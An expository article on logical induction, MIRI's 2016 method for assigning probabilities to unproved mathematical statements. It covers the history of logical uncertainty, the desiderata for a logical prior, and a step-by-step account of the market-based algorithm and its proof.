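# Logical induction: a solved problem in agent foundations and what it shows about mathematical work on AI alignment

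## The problem of giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and of revising those probabilities as proofs come in. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it in September 2016. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) states a condition that reasonable probabilities over mathematics should meet and proves that a computer program can meet it. The result belongs to agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical accounts of ideal reasoning and decision-making in the hope that they will help people build AI systems they can trust. People often cite it as a solved problem from an AI alignment agenda, though the researchers called it a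 "partial solution". The problem of assigning such probabilities is much older than MIRI, and several good attempts had failed to solve it.

### Not knowing what one could work out

Suppose an observer knows exactly which program a computer runs. The observer can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, so only an observation can settle it. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which concerns what follows from things one already knows. More thinking can remove it without any new observation.

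In the slides for a talk on *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues compare two probabilities. The probability that an unseen ten-sided die shows a 7 stays at 10 per cent however long one thinks about it. The probability that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 also starts at 10 per cent, but a day's work might lower it to 1 per cent, and unlimited work lowers it to zero. An initial guess of 50 per cent would have been worse than 10 per cent, and the researchers call for a principled theory that implies this.

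### Coherence, omniscience and Dutch books

Standard probability theory does not explain how to give probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If φ is true, then "1+1=2 implies φ" is also true, because in logic anything implies a truth. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly rational reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning makes the reasoner certain that it is false. The reasoner therefore cannot give φ a probability of 10 per cent in either case.

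The general property at work here is coherence. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, define it relative to a formal theory T that is strong enough to describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is coherent if:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of T;
- P(φ) = 0 whenever φ contradicts T;
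- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

The rule about implication follows from these. If T proves that A implies B, then "A and not B" has probability 0, so P(A) equals P(A ∧ B), which cannot exceed P(B). Every true statement about the output of a program that halts is a theorem, since a record of the run is a proof. A coherent reasoner is thus certain in advance of what every such program will print. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, because the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about some things, but not about the digits of pi. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic can be unsure which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the "true" natural numbers.

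A famous argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gives a reason not to drop coherence. Working separately around 1930, they treated a probability as a betting price. Someone who gives A a probability of 60 per cent will buy or sell a ticket for 60 cents if it pays a dollar when A is true. If the same person also gives "not A" 60 per cent, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the reasoner but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book, and only coherent reasoners are immune to all Dutch books.

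The Dutch book argument for obeying the laws of probability demands too much in mathematics, because it implies that rational people know every theorem. If a reasoner gives φ a probability of 10 per cent and φ is a theorem, a bookmaker who has run the computation can pay 10 cents for a ticket that is sure to return a dollar. Ellery Eells made the point in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

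### Attempts from 1950 to 2014

The statistician I. J. Good saw in 1950 that coherence requires omniscience, and proposed a weaker condition for reasoners with limited powers. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that a fully coherent assignment of probabilities is a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of settling every sentence that the axioms leave open. This describes very well what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, but not what it should believe before then.

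In a 1967 philosophy paper, Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and wanted guesses about unproved mathematical claims to match how often similar claims are true. In another paper that year, Ian Hacking loosened the rules of probability so that a reasoner has to respect an implication only once it knows the implication holds. This removes the absurdity about 1+1=2. But as Garrabrant and colleagues object in *Logical Induction*, it leaves open what the probabilities should be when people suspect a connection but haven't proved it, which is when a theory is needed.

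Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, yet general relativity gained much credit for explaining it. On the standard account it should have gained none, because if the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | theory) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives P(theory | e) = P(theory). Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), treated "the theory entails e" as a further sentence, one that a scientist can be unsure of and later learn. Discovering the entailment then raises confidence in relativity. Eells found flaws in this proposal and in Hacking's. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, later argued that no approach of Garber's kind can solve the problem of old evidence. Even if one could, Garber's device only permits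 uncertainty about logical relations, without specifying how uncertain a scientist should be.

In 2012 Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, sought an algorithm that takes a sentence and a number n and returns a probability, such that the probabilities converge as n grows and their limits are coherent. Demski's construction draws sentences at random and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the collection. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a later post about a variant that samples computer programs instead of sentences, describes Demski's assignment as both coherent and computably approximable. This was progress because no computable assignment can be coherent outright. But coherence in the limit does not constrain the probabilities at any finite n. A program could give a theorem any probability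 until it finds a proof, then jump to 1, and still meet this requirement. If the theorem is about the output of a slow computation, the program's probabilities may become reasonable only after it has run the computation, when they are no longer needed.

Marcus Hutter and three co-authors wanted the limiting probabilities to meet further conditions. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), they built a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) that avoids certainty without proof and learns general laws from their instances. The paper ends with ideas for how an artificial agent might approximate this prior. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed another prior in a report for MIRI, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. Like Hacking, he applied the rule about implications only to those somebody had proved, which again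 left no guidance for the period before a proof.

### What no computable method can do

Hutter hoped for an approximation, but a theorem shows that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also follow a rule that goes back to Gaifman's 1964 paper. The rule applies to claims of the form "every number has property F", where a computer can check F for any given number. Logicians call these Π₁ statements, and one example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The rule, which looks like common sense, is that belief in the general claim should approach certainty as the checked cases grow to cover all the numbers.

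The reason is easiest to see if the rule covers all general claims, including those whose instances no computer can check. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give the argument in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. A coherent P assigns 1 to true checkable facts about particular numbers and 0 to false ones, since the axioms settle all of these. By Gaifman's rule, a general claim whose instances all have probability 1 also gets probability 1. A single false instance, which has probability 0, makes the general claim's probability 0. The same reasoning applies to claims that generalise over those claims, and so on without end. P therefore assigns 1 to exactly the true statements of arithmetic. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, whereas such formulas can define anything a program can compute in the limit. So P cannot be the limit of a program's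 guesses. According to *Logical Induction*, the conflict remains if the rule covers only Π₁ statements.

Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski proved a stronger result at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) made it public in December 2014. The result assumes only a very weak form of coherence. If a computable method converges on certainty about true Π₁ statements as it is given their instances, then it assigns arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true statements at the next level of complexity. These statements have the form "for every x there is a y such that...", as does the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. A method that generalises as Gaifman wanted will therefore eventually assign low probabilities to some simple true statements, even though nothing has disproved them.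 This ruled out Hutter's prior as something for a machine to approximate. Later researchers had to choose between accepting this flaw and giving up Gaifman's rule, and logical induction gives up the rule.

Another obstacle was the order in which proofs arrive. Suppose a reasoner starts from sensible probabilities and updates on each new theorem in the ordinary Bayesian way. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so it tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post on this effect, shows how someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can exploit it. They can lower a statement's probability by revealing many things that it implies, then raise it by revealing many things that imply it. With this simple updating method, the swings can continue forever. People can experience a milder version of the effect.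 Hearing of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that lets one cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the same size, may lower someone's confidence in the axiom of choice, on which the theorem depends.

Philosophers still work on this problem. Mercier and colleagues start from two conditions that Hilary Putnam set for a logic of scientific confirmation: its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should in some sense be accessible. They examine a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 and find that its probabilities are not definable in arithmetic, by the argument just given. Dropping Gaifman's rule does not help if every model has the same fixed domain of objects, because the rule then follows from the other axioms. Definable probabilities do exist if certainty is required only for what is provable, rather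 than for everything true. To construct them, one can go through all sentences in order, accept each unless those already accepted refute it, and then mix several such completions together. A program can approach the resulting probabilities in the limit, but it cannot compute at any stage how close it is. None of these assignments is computable outright, because a computable one could be used to compute a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

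Mercier and colleagues regard limits without rates of convergence as useless to finite beings, and say they remain unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They do not cite the work on logical induction. Their theorems are compatible with it, since a logical inductor is a sequence of computable probability assignments whose limit is coherent but uncomputable. However, their objection about rates applies fully to logical induction.

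### Why MIRI put the problem on its agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's research agenda, and logical uncertainty was one of four topics in its part on highly reliable agents. They illustrated it with a box that has a hole at the top for a ball, two exits, and a complicated contraption inside. A reasoner may know every detail of the contraption and still be unable to say which exit the ball will come out of. They argued that nearly all the reasoning of a machine smarter than people would be like this. An agent faces this kind of uncertainty whenever it asks where a plan would lead, what a program would do if run, or what follows from something it has just seen.

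Agent foundations researchers worried most about an AI system that designs its own successor or rewrites itself. Such a system has to judge a program it cannot fully simulate, because if it could foresee everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than its designer. The safety of the result would depend on how good that judgement was. An agent that is part of the world it models has a similar difficulty, since it cannot compute all of that world in advance. But the existing tools for studying rational agents, including game theory and Bayesian networks, all assume logical omniscience.

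Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would supply useful concepts for reasoning in general. MIRI did not expect to install the theory itself in a machine. The agenda's model was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No machine can run it, but people used the concepts of trees and backtracking to design the programs that do play. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that the theory ought to come before the application where mistakes could be catastrophic. They offered this as an argument for doing the research, but did not demonstrate that the research would succeed. They conceded that it was unclear how far probabilities over logical sentences capture the reasoning of a realistic agent.

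### Seventeen wishes and no test

The agenda posed two technical problems. One, "Impossible Possibilities", is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic. The other, "Logical Priors", is to find a satisfactory set of starting probabilities that such a reasoner can approximate. Soares and Fallenstein judged that neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's "seems fully satisfactory", and wrote that nobody yet knew which properties to want in a logical prior, or which were possible. In the abstract of their companion paper, *Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty*, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they wrote that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

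Researchers did not even agree that priors were the right object to study. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a post from the same circle, separates choosing a coherent prior from logical uncertainty proper. It treats logical uncertainty as a problem of prediction under time pressure, in which the task is to design a fast program that guesses the output of a slow one.

People collected properties that a good reasoner should have, to use in place of a test. *Logical Induction* gathers 17 of them from the literature and calls them desiderata.

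| No. | Desideratum | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the probabilities |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With endless thinking time, beliefs obey logic and probability |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs at finite times roughly respect logical relations, even before either claim has a proof |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities follow the rate at which similar claims are true |
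| 5 | Calibration | About 30 per cent of the claims held at 30 per cent are true |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof or disproof |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets a probability above zero |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions match those of an ideal, uncomputable predictor of sequences |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem |
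| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a general claim approaches certainty as its instances come in |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use |
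| 15 | Decision rationality | Thinking goes to the claims that matter for a decision, at the least cost |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known |

This list is a loose specification. Desiderata 1, 2 and 13 cannot all hold, so no method could satisfy the whole list. The items also differ in kind, since 14 is about practical speed while 2 concerns a state that no reasoner will reach. Garrabrant and colleagues say that introspection may not be desirable, because it is unclear where knowing that one knows should stop, and that the fourth item is hard to state formally. The list also gives no weights to its items, so a referee could not have used it to choose between two proposals that met different halves of it.

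### Two halves of an answer

In its own work up to the spring of 2016, MIRI made items 3 and 4 on the list precise enough to prove something about each.

The fourth became the "Benford test". In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. One early member is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody will ever compute its first digit. But the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so the first digit is 1 with frequency log₁₀(2), or about 30.1 per cent, and that seems the only reasonable probability for "the first digit is a 1". A program passes the test if, within a set limit on running time, it gives such sentences probabilities that converge to log₁₀(2) as the numbers grow.

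A program could pass a test on a single sequence by having the answer written into it, so the general test covers every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To define this, let a short program W pick out a subsequence, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m it picks. The sequence counts as an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and every W, |r − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m, where K(W) is the length of W in bits. This means that no quick way of selecting cases finds a subsequence whose frequency differs from p by more than chance would allow. The algorithm that passes the test searches for a reference class, defined by a simple program that accepts the sentence in question along with others whose truth it has already checked. It then tries to split that class with further programs, and assigns the frequency that best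 survives these attempts. According to the paper, the algorithm is too slow for practical use. Unlike Demski's method, it is also not designed to satisfy the laws of probability in the limit.

*Uniform Coherence* dealt with the third item; MIRI later renamed the property "inductive coherence". Its central idea is to stop following one sentence for ever and to ask instead what the program believes at step n about the nth sentence of a list. The list must be one that a machine can write out quickly, reaching its nth sentence in a time that grows only polynomially with n. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that the program gives φ at step n. The property requires that:

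- the probability of a contradiction goes to 0;
- if each sentence on a list provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to some value;
- if for every n exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

These conditions are stronger than they look. Take any quickly written list of theorems and put a contradiction in each of the other two places in the third condition. The contradictions' probabilities tend to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1. The program therefore assigns high probability to the theorems about as fast as a machine can list them, even if the lengths of their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a modified version of Demski's method has this property. The guarantee covers only the number of steps the program needs, and a single step may take exponential time or worse. The property also doesn't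 imply anything about frequencies, so such a program need not give a probability of 10 per cent to a distant digit of pi being a 7.

By 2016, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* had developed the work on frequencies that began with the Benford test, but with very weak bounds on how long its algorithm takes to converge. According to MIRI's announcement that year, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, researchers did not have probability theory as a guide, so they were using intuition to pick out attractive properties and then finding out which ones were possible. They could now achieve either of the two properties alone, but the techniques for one did not seem to help with the other, and the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. Researchers still needed a single algorithm with both properties.

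## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

MIRI found the algorithm it lacked in the spring of 2016 by weakening the Dutch book argument's requirement of safety from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can write out quickly, and they let each of these bookmakers win some money, as long as the winnings do not grow without limit. They designed their algorithm to meet just two of the 17 desiderata, computability and approximate inexploitability. Desiderata 2 to 11 then followed as theorems.

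### Prices, proofs and worlds

The framework uses the betting prices of Ramsey and de Finetti, with shares in place of their tickets. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at its own prices. A *pricing* is a computable function that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day, so Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The days are steps in a computation, with no fixed limit on how long each one takes.

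Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner recording its beliefs in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, filled in one column at a time. Writing the beliefs down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

The reasoner receives new knowledge through a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. Dₙ holds everything proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner's task is to assign high prices to sentences before the process proves them and low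 prices to sentences before it refutes them.

A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Dₙ contains "A or B", for example, a world in which both A and B are false is inconsistent with it. This is a weak kind of consistency, because a world may make both "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" true until the deductive process has listed enough sentences to rule this out. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because a program can check it for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program can decide in general whether an assignment contradicts the axioms of arithmetic.

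### Traders

Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents. The order 3φ − 2ψ means "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ", and it costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. The trader then holds −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ, whose value depends on the world.

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Net worth after paying 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 | +$0.40 |
| true | false | $3 | +$2.40 |
| false | true | −$2 | −$2.60 |
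| false | false | $0 | −$0.60 |

If the deductive process now lists "ψ implies φ", the third row drops out. The worst-case loss falls from $2.60 to 60 cents, although both sentences are still open.

Every order is worth zero at the market's own prices, because the trader buys and sells at those prices. A trader can profit only if later proofs show that the prices were wrong.

For each day n, a trader supplies a *trading strategy*, which contains a formula for each sentence it wants to trade. The formula gives the number of shares to buy as a function of all the prices up to and including day n, and a negative number means a sale. Traders may build these formulas only from prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and a form of division, 1/max(1, x), that cannot divide by zero. For example, the formula "the price of φ on day 6 minus the price of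 ψ on day 7, or zero if that is negative" gives an order for 0.3 shares when those prices are 50 and 20 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that arbitrages φ against its double negation ¬¬φ ("it is not the case that not φ"). It subtracts the price of φ from the price of ¬¬φ, buys that many shares of φ and sells the same number of ¬¬φ. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬φ for 5 cents. φ and ¬¬φ have the same truth value in every world, so the two holdings cancel and the trader keeps a cent. A price gap of δ dollars yields a sure profit of δ² dollars. If φ is more expensive, the trader sells φ and buys ¬¬φ for the same profit, and in either case it doesn't need to know anything about φ.

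A *trader* is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time that grows only polynomially with n. The program receives the number of the day, and its formulas can refer to prices, but it is not given a list of what has been proved. To act on a theorem, it must either find the proof itself or have the theorem written into it. Since the definition covers every such program, for any theorem, some trader has it written in, much like the well-informed bookmaker in Eells's objection.

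The polynomial limit was chosen for convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a "dumber" reasoner that runs faster. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark that the limit is not crucial to the definition.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, the deductive process lists the sentence on day 30, and a trader buys one share every day. Before day 30, the sentence is still false in some worlds, and in those worlds the trader loses 50 cents a day, for a total of $14.50 by day 29. From day 30 on, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader is 50 cents up on every share it has bought, and its profit grows without limit as it keeps buying.

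The general definition collects the trader's net worth on every day and in every world that is consistent with the proofs so far. In symbols, this is the set of all values

W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W consistent with Dₙ,

where Tᵢ is the trade that the strategy for day i produces at the market's prices, and W(...) is what the accumulated cash and shares are worth in W. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above.

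A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unbounded and its possible losses are bounded. A gambler who pays 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute does not meet this definition. There is always a world in which the sentence is true and another in which it is false, so the gambler's possible gains and losses are both unbounded. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a subtler failure. A trader buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money on every batch, but before each sale there is a world in which the shares it holds are worthless, and the loss in that world grows with every batch, so this trader does not exploit the market. A trader that makes a safe dollar and then stops doesn't exploit the market either, because its gains are bounded.

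A trader can exploit a market without holding any share that the deductive process settles. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, which costs $5. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this forever. The definition therefore constrains the prices of undecidable sentences too.

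An earlier draft used special rules to enforce relations of this kind, according to *market logic i*, a later post about the framework. A trader who owned equal amounts of S and "not S" could exchange them with the market maker for cash. At prices of 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. In the published version, traders can bet on any combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". It needs no such rules because every world used to value the traders' holdings already follows the logic of those words.

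A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues call the idea "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics". In the slides for their talk, they write the criterion as an implication that must hold for every polynomial-time trader: if the trader's lowest possible net worth is above minus infinity, then its highest possible net worth is below plus infinity.

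The logical induction criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices, whereas the older Dutch book argument applies to a single set of probabilities at one moment. A trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite number of days, so the prices on any one day, or on the first million days, can be absurd without violating the criterion.

### Why orders must change smoothly with prices

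A market is a computation, and the language of arithmetic can describe computations, so it contains sentences about the market's prices. With Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, one can construct a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price on a certain day is below 50 cents.

Suppose a trader could buy a share of χ whenever that day's price was below 50 cents, and sell one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true, so the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false, so the trader has received 50 cents for a worthless share. The trader would trade and make a profit at any price.

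The restriction on formulas excludes this trader because all the permitted operations are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. The nearest permitted strategy has to move continuously from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and vary the quantity linearly from +1 to −1 in between. At exactly 50 cents, χ is false because 50 is not below 50, but the trader makes nothing from this because it neither buys nor sells. A narrower band would not help, because a continuous formula that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as meaning that traders see prices only to a finite precision.

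They also consider a series of such sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when its price on its own day is below some threshold p. They prove that in a logical inductor the prices on those days converge to p. If p is 80 per cent, the price on the day gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and to any such trader it looks 80 per cent likely to end up just below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident in the claim makes it false and doubting it makes it true, so your belief ends up hovering around 80 per cent.

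### A market with two traders

The smallest interesting market has one sentence, φ, and two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first trader wants 0.8 − p shares. It buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second wants 3(0.4 − p) shares, so it buys below 40 cents and sells above, and it trades three times as heavily for any given gap. Their orders cancel when

(0.8 − p) + 3(0.4 − p) = 2 − 4p = 0,

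which gives a price of 50 cents. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3 shares. The price is an average of the two opinions, with three times as much weight on the second because that trader bets three times as hard. If φ turns out to be true, the first trader gains 15 cents and the second loses 15 cents, and the reverse happens if φ is false. Whoever set the price loses nothing in either case.

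With two sentences, it is no longer possible to find the prices one at a time. Suppose a third trader deals only in ¬¬φ and wants 0.8 − q shares of it at a price of q. Left alone, this trader would hold ¬¬φ at 80 cents while φ stayed at 50. Now add the arbitrageur described earlier, who buys q − p shares of φ and sells q − p shares of ¬¬φ. Its orders for each sentence depend on both prices, so the two equations have to balance together:

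- for φ: 2 − 4p + (q − p) = 0;
- for ¬¬φ: 0.8 − q − (q − p) = 0.

The solution prices φ at about 53 cents and ¬¬φ at about 67 cents. The arbitrageur has cut the gap from 30 cents to 13 and makes nearly 2 cents a day in every world, which the other traders lose. If it traded ten times as heavily, the gap would shrink to about 2 cents.

### MarketMaker: prices that defeat one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues build their algorithm, LIA, from three subroutines. The first, MarketMaker, takes one trading strategy and finds prices at which it gains almost nothing in any world. The strategy can be the sum of many others. In the toy market, for example, the two traders together are equivalent to one trader who wants 2 − 4p shares.

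If the strategy involves k sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Prices can be adjusted by a rule that adds to each one the number of shares that the trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to dollars is odd. The rule is continuous because the orders are continuous, and it sends every point of the cube to a point of the cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

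At this fixed point, each sentence is in one of three situations:

- The trader does not trade it.
- The trader buys it. The rule would then raise the price, unless the price is already a dollar, so it must be a dollar. Nobody can profit by paying a dollar for something that is worth at most a dollar.
- The trader sells it. By the same reasoning the price is zero, and nobody can profit by giving shares away.

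The trader therefore makes no profit in any world. In the toy market, the fixed point is the clearing price of 50 cents. If a trader instead wanted 1.5 − p shares, it would still buy half a share at a price of a dollar. The price would stop there, and the trader would pay 50 cents for a half share that can return at most 50 cents.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but applying the rule repeatedly may not reach it. In the toy market, the rule turns a price of 60 cents into 20 cents, then alternates between a dollar and zero forever. The exact fixed point may also involve irrational prices, which a program cannot write down. MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force, going through all possible lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Only the truth values of the k sentences matter, so each list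 requires checking at most 2ᵏ cases. The search always ends, because the trade gains nothing at the fixed point and, by continuity, gains very little at rational prices close enough to it.

The trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on, so it makes less than a dollar over all time. Its net worth is therefore bounded above, which means it does not exploit the market.

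### Budgeter and TradingFirm: all traders in one

MarketMaker stops one trader from exploiting the market, but the criterion requires a market that stops infinitely many. Adding all their strategies together and giving the sum to MarketMaker can fail, because one trader's unbounded losses could hide another's unbounded profits. The combined strategy would then look harmless even though the second trader was exploiting the market.

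Budgeter deals with this by capping losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that its net worth can never fall below −b in any world that is still consistent with the proofs. Say the budget is $5, and in some world the trader's past orders have already lost $3, so that $2 is left. If today's order would lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the whole order. In general it multiplies the order by

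1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left),

calculated for the world in which this factor is smallest. Today's loss depends on today's prices, so the factor is itself a formula in the prices. It uses only permitted operations, and the result is again a valid strategy. If the trader's past orders have already used up the budget in some world that was consistent with the proofs at the time, Budgeter cancels all its orders from then on.

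A trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, so any budget above that limit leaves its trades unchanged. But nobody can tell in advance which budget is large enough. The trader that bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents a day needed $14.50 to last until the proof arrived. With a budget of $14, it would have had to stop one day too early and would have missed its later profits.

TradingFirm therefore includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. This requires a list of all the efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. TradingFirm runs each program for the number of steps that its polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as placing no order. The list then contains all the efficiently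 computable traders and nothing else.

Trader number k joins the firm on day k. The firm's strategy for day n is the sum

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with a budget of b dollars).

The sum over budgets is infinite, but a program can still calculate it. By any given day, each trader can have lost only a limited amount, so every budget above some size leaves the trader's orders unchanged. The terms for those budgets can therefore be combined into one.

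These weights keep the firm's total losses small. Trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which costs the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars. Added up over all k and b, this comes to $2. If any budgeted trader makes unlimited profits, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them. That fraction may be tiny (about one part in 33.5 million for trader 10 with a budget of $15), but a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

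### LIA and the proof that it works

On day n, TradingFirm computes its combined strategy from LIA's past prices and the proofs in Dₙ. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and these become LIA's probabilities for day n. Sentences that do not appear in the strategy get a price of zero. The process repeats the next day with one more trader.

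The proof that LIA meets the criterion is by contradiction. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices.

1. This trader is number k on the firm's list, for some k. Because it joins on day k, the firm misses its first k − 1 trades, but these change its net worth by only a finite amount. The version in the firm still exploits the market.
2. Its possible losses have a limit, so some whole number b is above that limit. With a budget of b dollars, it trades as it would without a budget.
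3. The firm holds a share of 2^(−k−b) in this trader's results, and everyone else in the firm can lose at most $2 in total. The firm's net worth is then bounded below and unbounded above.
4. But MarketMaker chose every day's prices so that the firm's total gain stays below a dollar in every world. This contradicts step 3, so no such trader exists.

The argument works for any deductive process, and a program can carry out every step of the construction. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved that computable logical inductors exist for any deductive process whose axioms a program can list.

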